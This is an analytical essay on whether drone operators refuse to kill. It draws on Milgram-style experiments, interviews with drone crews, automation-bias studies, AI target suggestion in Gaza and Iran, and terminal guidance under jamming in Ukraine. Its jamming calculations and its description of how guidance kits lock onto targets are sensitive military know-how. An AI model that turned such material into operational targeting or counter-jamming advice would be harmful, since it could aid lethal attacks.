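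The premise that people are reluctant to kill rests partly on S.L.A. Marshall's claim that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in Second World War battles. Historians later found little evidence that Marshall had collected the data. Physical closeness also does not reliably stop people from killing. Lee points to Rwanda in 1994, where attackers killed as many as a million people, mainly with machetes and farm tools.

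Grossman's premise that distance hides the victim was reasonable for bombers, but he wrote before armed drones existed. It is also doubtful that reluctance to kill predicts refusal, because people refuse for other reasons. Richard Rynearson, the Reaper pilot who would not help kill an American citizen, objected on constitutional grounds at a briefing.

Grossman's failure to find refusals is also weak evidence, because a bomber crew that didn't want to hit a city could drop its bombs in a field and blame the weather instead of openly refusing.

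### Milgram's experiments on closeness

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the classic experiments on closeness and obedience in the early 1960s. He told volunteers that they were helping with research on learning. Each time the learner gave a wrong answer, the volunteer was told to press a switch that seemed to give him an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 each time, up to 450. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue. Milgram ran four versions with 40 men in each, moving the learner closer to the volunteer each time.

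| Where the learner was | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, silent except for pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| In another room, with his protests audible | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Beside the volunteer, who had to force his hand onto a metal plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, hearing the man who appeared to receive the shocks made almost no difference to obedience, but obedience fell sharply once volunteers could see him. A Reaper crew's situation matches none of these versions, because the crew sees its target but hears only people on its own side through its headsets.

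Milgram also varied how close the experimenter was. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers went to 450 volts, and some gave weaker shocks while assuring him that they were following instructions. In another version, where somebody else pressed the switch and the volunteer only read out the test questions, 37 of 40 continued to the end.

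Supervision and the sharing of work may affect whether drone crews refuse more than their distance from the victim does. A Reaper crew's supervisors work on the same base, senior officers can watch the same video, and many people share the work. If Milgram's results carry over, all of these conditions make refusal less likely, even if seeing the target clearly makes it more likely.

Milgram's results are open to criticism. The psychologist Gina Perry went through his archive and found that many volunteers had suspected the shocks were fake. The experimenter also pressed volunteers harder than the script allowed. And moving the learner into the room changed more than the distance, since the volunteer then had to face him.

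Other critics accept the results but reject Milgram's explanation that people under authority enter an "agentic state", attending to the authority and no longer caring about the victim. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, put 40 people through a virtual version of the experiment and compared them with 20 who did not take part in it. Those giving the shocks tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer as they read out the choices, so they still cared about the learner.

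*Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) restaged five versions of Milgram's obedience experiment with 14 professional actors who stayed in character. How far the actors went depended on whether they identified more with the experimenter or with the learner, and nearly all of them stopped when the experimenter told them they had no choice. The sample was small, with fewer than three actors per version on average. Still, if identification explains obedience, a crew that believes in its war will fire at any distance, but might refuse an order that betrays what it thought it was fighting for.

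### Killing through a video link

Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating Milgram's procedure in full, so Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, replaced the learner with a computer-generated woman. The numbers below are from the review *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*. Of 34 participants, 23 could see and hear her throughout. The other 11 met her at the start, but then a curtain hid her and they could communicate with her only by text. All 11 gave every shock, while six of the 23 withdrew early.

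This is some evidence that hiding a victim reduces refusal, but the groups were small. If six of the 34 participants would have withdrawn whatever they saw, chance alone would have put all six in the larger group about one time in 13. The participants also knew that nobody was being hurt.

Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, came closer to the situation of a drone operator by asking people to kill ladybirds by remote control. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that each of 317 students received ten ladybirds in clear capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up but left them alive. The students were told to kill at least two to test the machine, and could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it over a video link, half believing it was nearby and half believing it was on the other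 side of the country.

Students on the video link killed more ladybirds than those in the room. But whether they thought the machine was nearby or thousands of kilometres away made no significant difference, according to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017). If this also holds for killing people, working through a screen would affect an FPV pilot five kilometres from a trench about as much as it affects a Reaper pilot in Nevada.

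The results of the ladybird experiment may well not apply to drone pilots. A pilot may watch a target's family, while the students saw nothing comparable. Nobody ordered the students to kill more than two ladybirds, and they could stop whenever they liked, whereas a pilot who stops may have to defy a commander. Students who killed more also reported fewer bad feelings, but this may only be because those who minded least killed the most.

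### Watching one person for weeks

The opposing argument is that drones make killing harder because the crew gets to know the target. The crew sees a man greet his neighbours and play with his children, and after the strike it may watch his funeral. Brandon Bryant, a former American sensor operator diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, told interviewers that it was especially hard to guide a missile onto a man he had just seen with his family. One operator quoted by Jevglevskaja and Galliott called this closeness "cognitive combat intimacy".

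Crews do react physically. In *The Distance Paradox*, Lee (2019) recalls noticing, just after a Reaper crew launched a missile, that everyone on the headset had stopped breathing. A British pilot who had killed from both an ordinary aircraft and a Reaper told Lee that his body responded the same way each time, with a dry mouth and a sick feeling in the stomach.

The best evidence on long observation comes from Campo, a U.S. Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown Predators and Reapers. For his thesis he interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed someone by drone. He asked those who had tracked a target for more than a day whether they had formed a personal connection with him. All said no, and they reacted to the killing much like those who had barely watched their targets. High-definition video made no measurable difference either, though some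 noticed more gore.

This counts against the idea that watching somebody for weeks makes a crew unwilling to kill him, but not conclusively. Some crew members may not have wanted to admit to a senior officer that they had grown fond of a target. The sample would also have excluded anyone who had grown too attached to their only target to fire on him.

Watching targets can also make crews more eager to kill. Matt Martin, a Predator pilot, watched the followers of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, an al-Qaeda ally, commit atrocities against civilians in Iraq. He wrote that nothing in his career would have satisfied him more than helping to take Zarqawi down. The effect of watching may therefore depend more on what the crew sees than on how long they watch.

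Crews also grow close to the soldiers they protect. In *On having very long arms*, Nagel and Waldmann report that people judge a duty to help as stronger when the helper's equipment is near the victim, even if the helper is far away. A Reaper above an ambushed patrol is such equipment, and its crew usually helps by firing. Blair, a Predator pilot, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, write that watching someone you care about go through danger is quite different from going through it yourself. The camera makes the target seem more human to the crew, but it can also give them a stronger reason to kill him.

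Sharing responsibility for a strike changes how people react to the same footage. One pilot complained to Campo that young intelligence analysts, who watched strikes on bigger screens than the crew had, celebrated the deaths until somebody told them to calm down. Other squadrons reported that some analysts were badly shaken. Campo's evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that seeing a death clearly is not enough to make someone take it seriously.

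### How much distress drone crews report

The largest survey that Campo discusses, by the military psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues in 2014, covered 1,084 American drone operators and found that 4.3 percent had symptoms matching moderate to extreme PTSD. This is at the low end of the 4 to 18 percent that the researchers give for troops returning from the battlefield. But according to Campo, the survey mixed aircrew with support staff, and people who had killed with people who hadn't. In three squadrons he visited, between 42 and 64 percent of the pilots had fired a weapon in combat.

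Other surveys have found different rates. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* cites a study by Nelson and colleagues in which 8.2 percent of U.S. Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. That figure counts new cases over two years, while Chappelle's counts people with symptoms at one time, so comparing them doesn't show that Army operators suffer PTSD at twice the rate.

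Gal, Shelef and colleagues surveyed 41 drone operators in Israel for *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (2016) and found no clinical PTSD. Nine had mild depression and 11 scored above the cut-off for anxiety. Those with more than three years in the job scored about twice as high for depression as newer operators. The operators had passed a demanding selection and volunteered for the study, and only about 30 completed the trauma questionnaires. Gal and colleagues also cite American research that found no current PTSD caused by remote warfare, and other research that found drone operators at greater risk than soldiers who had fought in person.

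Drone operators can be distressed for reasons other than killing. In April 2011, Chappelle and colleagues reported on 600 Predator and Reaper operators and intelligence staff, 15 percent of whom were very or extremely stressed. None listed combat among their main sources of stress. They complained about long hours, shift work and understaffing.

PTSD questionnaires may also miss moral injury, which may matter most for refusal. Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own values. Someone can have it without the flashbacks and constant alertness typical of PTSD. Molendijk and colleagues estimate that it affects between 5 and 25 percent of soldiers in general, a range too wide for comparing drone crews with other groups.

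Campo asked his interviewees more directly about killing. About 94 percent reported an emotional, social or mental reaction to their first strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around* reports that about 74 percent reacted emotionally. Many of the reactions were good, such as pride in protecting soldiers, and about a fifth of those who reacted emotionally had both good and bad feelings about the same strike.

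### Why distress is poor evidence of refusal

People often cite such figures as evidence that remote crews still have a conscience, and they may well be right. But everyone in Campo's sample had killed, so all those who were upset by their first strike had carried it out. Sensor operator Stephen Lewis became upset and asked to leave only after he had helped to kill a wounded man.

Distress after one strike could make a person more likely to refuse the next, depending on what upset them. In Campo's data, the odds of a bad emotional reaction were about seven times as high after a strike that killed or nearly killed somebody by mistake as after an ordinary first strike. A crew that remembers such a mistake might check more carefully for bystanders. The odds were also three times as high when friendly troops were in danger, and Campo says bad feelings often came from failing to protect them,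 so those crews might fire sooner the next time.

Some operators go numb or leave the job instead. A study that followed crews for several years and recorded which strikes they declined could separate these effects, but a one-time survey can't.

Low distress doesn't prove that a crew would obey any order. A pilot told Campo that he took "no pain and no pride" in his three strikes, each in support of soldiers facing an armed enemy. He might have felt little distress because he would have refused to fire at anyone else.

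### FPV pilots in Ukraine

The research on drone crews' reactions to killing comes mostly from the United States, Britain and Israel, and little of it concerns FPV pilots. Findings about Reaper crews may not apply to them, because an FPV pilot usually sees a target for minutes rather than weeks, may not see the result, and is in danger.

The conduct of drone operators in the war in Ukraine offers some evidence. In May 2023, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin was alone in a trench near Bakhmut when he gestured for mercy to a Ukrainian drone above him. The Wall Street Journal reported that the drone's crew, with their commander's approval, dropped him a note telling him to follow it, and he surrendered. Through the drone's camera, he could plead for his life with people several kilometres away. An FPV pilot would have had less opportunity to spare him, because an FPV drone's final dive lasts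 seconds.

In May 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians, including people on foot and in cars, in Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the river from Russian positions. It found that the attacks amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. The drones sent back live video, so the operators could see whom they were attacking. Some operators may have refused, and the commission would have had no way to count them. But enough obeyed to keep the attacks going for months, so a clear view of the victim does not reliably prevent attacks on civilians.

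### Safety from enemy fire

A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because waiting to find out who is inside could get him killed. A Reaper crew in Nevada can wait, because it will be unharmed even if it holds fire on a man who turns out to be dangerous, and it can't plead self-defence if it shoots. This should give the crew more room to refuse than a soldier on the ground has, especially in a planned strike on someone who is not attacking anybody at the time.

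Remote operators are much less free to hold fire when friendly troops are nearby. Josh, the British pilot who held fire on a man he believed was a farmer, was in no danger himself but was under pressure to protect the troops nearby. FPV pilots are even less free to hold fire, because a soldier they spare may later attack their own position.

Danger can also help someone who doesn't want to kill. An infantryman under fire can keep his head down and shoot at nothing, and nobody will ask why. A Reaper crew works in a quiet room where every word and image is recorded, so it has to justify holding fire. Jevglevskaja and Galliott argue that this can take moral courage. They also mention a more hopeful view, that commanders who know the mission is being recorded will be more careful about what they order.

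This suggests that operators' physical safety does most to encourage refusal when the order is to attack people who threaten no one. A soldier facing an angry crowd might fire out of panic, but a drone crew given the same order would not have fear as an excuse. Studies of drone crews have not tested this reasoning about motives.

### How many crew members declined

Campo asked his interviewees whether they had ever opted out of flying or firing. Four of the 111, or 3.6 percent, had done so to avoid killing. Two told their leaders and the other two quietly rearranged the flying schedule, much as some of Milgram's volunteers disobeyed when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone. Four more were averse to killing but carried on out of duty or loyalty to their squadron. One crew member explained, "If I don't do it, somebody else will have to."

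Another 22 people, more than a third of those he asked about it, had delayed or refused a strike because something "did not feel right". All 22 believed that firing at once would probably have killed people by mistake. They were catching errors, so their accounts are weak evidence of whether they would have refused to kill a correctly identified target for a bad reason.

These numbers show that some people do refuse at long range. They don't show whether drone crews refuse more or less often than infantry or bomber crews, because Campo had no comparison group. With so few cases, the true rate of opting out among similar crews could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent.

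The sample also leaves out the people most likely to refuse. Campo interviewed only volunteers who had killed, which excluded anyone who had declined every strike. A psychologist at one operational wing told him that at least ten crew members there had been taken off flying duties in four years because they were averse to killing. Others leave even earlier. The colonel in charge of training new crews at Holloman Air Force Base said he tells trainees they will kill people and gives them a chance to opt out.

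Letting reluctant people go is humane and probably spares some of them moral injury, but it leaves crews made up of those most willing to fire. Colleagues can add to the pressure. One crew member said he had refused to fly again with a pilot who announced that he was "not a shooter", because he thought such people put friendly troops at risk.

A hundred drones above the president's palace would need about 200 pilots and sensor operators. At Campo's rate of 3.6 percent, about seven of them would opt out. But the crews he studied were declining strikes in wars that most of them believed in, against people they had been told were enemies. Many more operators might refuse an order to fire on a crowd of their own citizens, so a president can't use a rate measured in Afghanistan to predict how many would.

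## Deciding from what the machine shows

Operators can judge whether a strike is right only from what they know. Josh, the British Reaper pilot, held fire because small details made an armed man look like a farmer. If the picture had been too coarse to show them, he would probably have fired, though he would have been just as scrupulous. Remote crews get most of their information about the people they may kill from a screen, and other people and machines help determine what appears on it.

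### From the street to the screen

*'People's Lives Are in Your Hands'* (Jones, 2021) describes sensor operators aiming the camera while an analyst watches the stream and asks them to zoom in, pull back or follow a particular moped. Every choice leaves something out. A close view may show that a man is carrying something but miss the bus about to turn the corner. If the video is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 50 metres of street, a person half a metre across takes up about 13 pixels. Widening the view to 500 metres brings in the bus but shrinks the person to about one pixel.

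The aircraft then compresses the video to fit it through the data link. Compression discards fine detail, so small or faint objects are the most likely to blur or vanish. A weak link may also drop whole frames.

Software increasingly adds target cues, which are marks, labels or rankings that show an operator what to look at or strike. Ukraine's Delta system streams live video with AI analysis, according to CSIS. The American equivalent for targeting, Palantir's Maven Smart System, identifies possible targets and queues them for commanders to consider, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A ranking can matter more than a label because a commander short of time may never review the targets ranked lowest.

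Some information never reaches the crew's screen, such as what an informant said or why an analyst put a man on a list. Bennet Miller's team, for instance, couldn't tell from the video that they were probably following the wrong man.

### A cue that is right half the time

Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 5 percent are valid targets. It correctly flags 90 percent of the valid targets and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the others.

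| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid targets | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Everything else | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 925 flagged objects, about 49 percent, are valid targets, so an operator who approved every flag would hit the wrong object more often than the right one. The software's maker could still truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate, because it classified 9,475 of the 10,000 objects correctly.

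The share of flags that are right depends heavily on where the software is used. It would be 95 percent if half the objects were valid targets, as they might be in a military convoy, but only about 15 percent if 1 percent were valid, as on a city street. A good result on a test range full of tanks is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust a flag in a town.

To tell valid targets from false alarms, an operator needs to see something the software didn't use. If the valid targets are rocket launchers disguised as lorries, and the software flags any lorry with a long, tube-shaped load, most of the false alarms will be lorries carrying pipes. Zooming in on the load won't help much, because it will look like a tube either way. The operator would do better to check whether the lorry came from an army depot or a builder's yard, and whether the men around it are soldiers.

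If this second check is as good as the software and makes its mistakes independently, it would pass 405 of the 450 real launchers and only about 24 of the 475 pipe lorries. About 94 percent of the remaining targets would then be valid, but 45 more launchers would escape. If the second check makes the same mistakes as the software, it passes all 475 pipe lorries and the operator is no better off.

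A correct flag isn't enough to decide whether to fire, because a vehicle accurately labeled "rocket launcher" may have a family sheltering behind it.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

How often people accept a wrong cue depends on the task. The largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After some practice, each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

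People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may be right, but changing an answer was often right too, so these rates are a better measure of willingness to take advice than of automation bias.

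*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, looked separately at good and bad advice from the AI. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong about the easier images, an estimated 8 percent of the cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18 percent of the public's. The cadets had more training in AI, but they took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, so training may not be the whole explanation.

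Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. This figure is probably much too high. The number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

But distrusting the machine can also get people killed. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

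In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online played drone operators deciding whether to fire. They saw eight pictures flash past, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Although it had warned them that it could be wrong, when it disagreed they reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online.

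*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), published by the Australian Army's research centre, reports the other experiment. In it, 54 officer cadets played a gunner protecting soldiers by remote control. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. The clips showed a correct label, a wrong label or none. The labels made no significant difference to whether the cadets fired correctly. A second test, with blurred video and 27 more cadets, also found no significant effect, although a test that small could easily miss a moderate one. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed.

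The cadets made many mistakes of their own. By the paper's estimates, even in clear video they had only about a 32 percent chance of correctly deciding not to fire on a man in military clothing with an oddly shaped camera.

The participants and tasks differed in many ways, but I expect it mattered most that the Australian cadets could check the label against an object in front of them, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a mark that had disappeared.

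The best evidence from serving soldiers suggests that they distrust targeting software. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

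That last result is good news only if the software is right, because an explanation that makes soldiers comfortable with a correct recommendation could also make them comfortable with a wrong one. The abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), says that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, but the participants were answering questions about hypothetical strikes, with no commander waiting for more targets.

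### Two strikes that people misread

On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada watched three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, about seven miles from American and Afghan troops. The crew reported them as a likely attacking force. The ground commander ordered a strike, and helicopters fired on the vehicles, killing 23 civilians and wounding 12, according to AP's *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths*.

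The drone's video had shown women and children. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the Army's investigator found that the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless. He also blamed command posts for failing to pass evidence and analysis to the ground commander, who knew little about who was in the vehicles.

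The transcripts show that the crew was under pressure to make a positive identification. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the air controller with the troops said that they "really need" one before they could start dropping bombs. A gunship that was also overhead then left because it was short of fuel. The Predator pilot told his crew, "so it's us," and the troops now depended on that one crew's description of one video.

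The helicopter crews had attacked based on someone else's description. They stopped firing after their first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present, the Southeast Missourian reported.

In Kabul on 29 August 2021, the military had far more video. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and 169 Afghans at the airport. According to intelligence reports, the next attack would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. As many as six Reapers followed one such car for eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, and the containers he loaded held water. A missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

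Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people and blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. CBS News reported that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but that nobody noticed at the time. Said found the child, but he had weeks to study footage that the strike team had to digest in hours.

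Said called the strike unusual and warned against drawing conclusions about drones in general. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his findings were too narrow and that the strike gives reason to doubt the underlying methods. The eight hours of surveillance support that criticism. Six aircraft gave the team several views of the car, but everyone was watching it because of the same suspicion, so each new stop looked like part of the plot.

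Neither investigation's published findings attribute the choice of target to software. A drone crew misread the convoy in Uruzgan, and in Kabul people matched a car to an intelligence tip. These strikes are therefore evidence of the limits of watching people on a screen, but they don't show that AI targeting is worse than human targeting. They do suggest how a wrong cue could mislead people, since the tip about a white Corolla worked much like a label on the car.

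### AI-generated targets in Gaza

Israel has used at least two AI systems to suggest targets in Gaza. Gospel suggests buildings, and Lavender suggests people it rates as likely militants. The magazine +972 reported that Lavender had selected more than 30,000 people with minimal human input and that officers knew that about 10 percent of them were false positives, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*. At that rate, at least 3,000 people on the list were not militants.

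Accounts differ on how carefully officers checked these names. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, which a commenter quotes on Schneier's blog, refers to reports that operators approved some suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

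According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, Israel's position is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Mimran, a legal scholar who has taken part in deliberations over targets, told SIGNAL Media that experts weigh the intelligence, the risks and the legality, and that commanders may disregard Gospel's recommendations. He was talking about Gospel, while the reports of 20-second approvals concern Lavender, so both accounts could be true.

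It is well established that these systems suggested targets on a large scale and that people formally approved them. Outsiders don't know how long a typical approval took, what the approver saw or how many suggestions officers rejected. If commanders did set the acceptable error rate in advance, an officer's trust in the software would matter less, because accepting its mistakes would already be policy. A pilot who received the target would see a building but couldn't tell how its occupant got onto the list.

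### AI-generated targets in Iran

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn statement that American forces in the 2026 war with Iran had used AI to help strike 2,000 distinct targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Lyngaas reports that tools including Anthropic's Claude sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders. Officials insist that people made every decision to strike, but they have not published how long each decision took or how often anyone said no.

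One American strike in February hit an elementary school and, according to Iranian state media, killed at least 168 children. Around the start of May, the Pentagon was still investigating, and it was unclear whether AI had contributed. An old map or an analyst's mistake could cause the same error, so the strike isn't yet evidence against AI targeting.

This kind of software also reduces the number of people who see the evidence. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Most of those 2,000 could not have stopped a strike alone, but any of them might have noticed something wrong and said so.

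Shereshevsky worries more about AI finding too many lawful targets than about it misidentifying them. The law of war permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they couldn't find them all. In his illustration, human analysts might identify 100 targets in a year, while AI could identify 50 in a day. An operator who might object to the scale of the destruction would see only one lawful target at a time.

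Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends or ranks targets for commanders.

### Does whoever controls the feed control the operator?

In the example of the drones above the president's palace, suppose his staff control what the hundred pilots see. They could label protesters as gunmen, keep the cameras away from the children, or replace the live video with a fake. Pilots who would never fire on a peaceful crowd might fire on what looked like an armed assault. If such deception always worked, keeping human pilots would provide no protection.

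The experiments suggest that false labels wouldn't always work. The Australian cadets largely ignored labels when they could see the object, and the helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped because of what they saw. A false label is most dangerous when pilots can't check it against the picture. They can check whether a crowd is carrying rifles, but not whether a man in a car is a terrorist.

Someone trying to deceive an operator takes less risk by hiding information than by adding a false label, which the operator might distrust. But an operator can still refuse because the display shows too little. Even if the president's staff hide every reason against a strike, a pilot who insists on seeing a good reason to fire will hold back.

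Operators also know things they didn't learn from the feed. Richard Rynearson refused to help kill an American citizen because of what he heard at a briefing. Pilots ordered to attack their own capital would probably have followed the election, and some would have friends in the crowd. They would be much harder to deceive than a crew watching a village on another continent. So control of the feed gives the most power over operators who know little about the place they are watching, which describes most Reaper crews in most wars.

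Independent sources help for the same reason the second check on the lorries did, but two reports from the same informant count as only one source.

A second viewer helps less if they have already heard what the first one thinks. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes an experiment in which flight crews given automated cues talked less before acting on wrong cues than crews using a paper checklist did. One remedy is to have the second viewer describe the scene before seeing any label, but this isn't enough by itself, because Holbrook's participants gave their own answer first and then abandoned it.

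Raw video lets an operator see a scene without the software's labels and replay what they missed. But it shows only what the camera was pointed at, and people overlook things in it, as the team in Kabul overlooked the child. Software that marked every person in the compound might have flagged the child if someone had configured it to detect children as well as targets.

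## Jamming and the move to weapons that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, drone pilots often lose the video feed just before the drone reaches its target. Many drone makers and soldiers see this as the main reason to let software finish an attack. They argue that enemy jammers cut the link between pilot and drone, mostly near the target, and that software on the drone can hit targets that pilots miss as a result. Armies will therefore adopt the software, and the last human decision about a strike will come earlier, before the drone reaches the jammer.

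Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but by late 2024 soldiers had them in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex describes the effect of jamming in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025). He had attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and said he could not have hit it without AI-assisted targeting.

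### Why the last kilometre is the worst

A receiver can pick out the pilot's signal only if it is strong enough compared with the noise on the same frequency. In open space, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so it is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. Suppose a pilot sends commands with a 1-watt transmitter from 10 kilometres away, and a 10-watt jammer stands 500 metres from the drone. If the antennas are equal, the jammer's signal at the drone is stronger by a factor of

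(10 ÷ 0.5²) ÷ (1 ÷ 10²) = 40 ÷ 0.01 = 4,000.

The jammer's extra power accounts for only a factor of ten, and the remaining factor of 400 comes from its being 20 times closer to the drone than the pilot is. Early in the same flight, when the drone is one kilometre from the pilot and 9.5 kilometres from the jammer, the pilot's signal is about nine times as strong as the jammer's.

Real links do better than this. Those that hop between frequencies force a jammer to spread its power over a wider band. If it spreads its 10 watts over a band 100 times as wide as the drone's channel, only a hundredth of its power falls in that channel, which cuts its advantage to 40 to 1. This helps explain why portable Russian jammers protect only about 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which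 draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers.

The same jammer does much less harm to the video, because the video receiver is beside the pilot. If the drone transmits at one watt, the jammer's signal at that receiver is about nine times as strong as the drone's, and a hill may block the jammer's signal altogether. The ground is often a bigger threat to the picture, because a drone that flies too low drops below the radio horizon, with the curve of the earth or an obstacle between it and the pilot. On flat ground, with the pilot's antenna four metres up, a drone 20 kilometres away passes below the horizon at a height of about eight metres. Woods and hills raise that height, so a pilot can lose the picture during the final dive even without jamming.

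Drones can also lose their links long before the last kilometre, and software that takes over only near the target can't help if they never get that far. One Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line, so drones had trouble staying connected from launch. Long-range drones have to cross a strip of jammers 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border.

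VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance kit, has a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area and the pilot can steer again. Drones on longer routes navigate by comparing the ground below them with stored satellite images. The claim that jamming is worst near the target fits short-range FPV drones best, because a drone flying 100 kilometres behind the front needs software for much more of its flight.

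### Marking a target and letting go

VGI-9 also steers the drone through its final approach. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission and flies the drone by hand to the target area, while the screen shows the signal-to-noise ratio. An enlarged view in one corner helps the pilot identify a target. The pilot then locks onto a point, and the software steers the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course with the right-hand stick, perhaps towards a thinner part of a tank's armour.

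A module from The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, works much the same way. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, and one program follows the target while another flies the drone. The module includes a camera and a small computer and costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS.

*Ukranian Drones* describes an attack that a Bumblebee, an American-made quadcopter, finished alone. Two Ukrainian operators, Lipa and Bober, compared a building with their imagery and a digital map and agreed that it was the target. Lipa then flipped the switch that let the drone attack on its own. The drone lost its connection on the way down, kept adjusting its course and exploded against an outside wall. Piloted drones had missed the same building. Nobody knew whether the explosion had hurt any Russian soldiers.

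Either man could have refused while they were checking the map, but once the link failed, they had no way to stop the drone if a civilian walked out of the door.

### Hit rates and the people who supply them

Most published hit rates come from people with an interest in the result. A Ukrainian official gave Reuters some of the earliest in July 2024, and CSIS collected others from pilots and companies. DroneXL (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation by C. J. Chivers, quotes one from a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, gives a Russian Telegram channel's figure for the Hornet, a larger drone from the same maker.

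| Who supplied the figure | Without onboard guidance | With onboard guidance | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% in most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a prediction | His government was buying guidance systems |
| People CSIS interviewed, 2025 | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for very skilled pilots | 70–80% | Many of them sold drones or guidance |
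| The Bumblebee's maker, 2026 | None given | Over 70% direct hits | Selling the drone |
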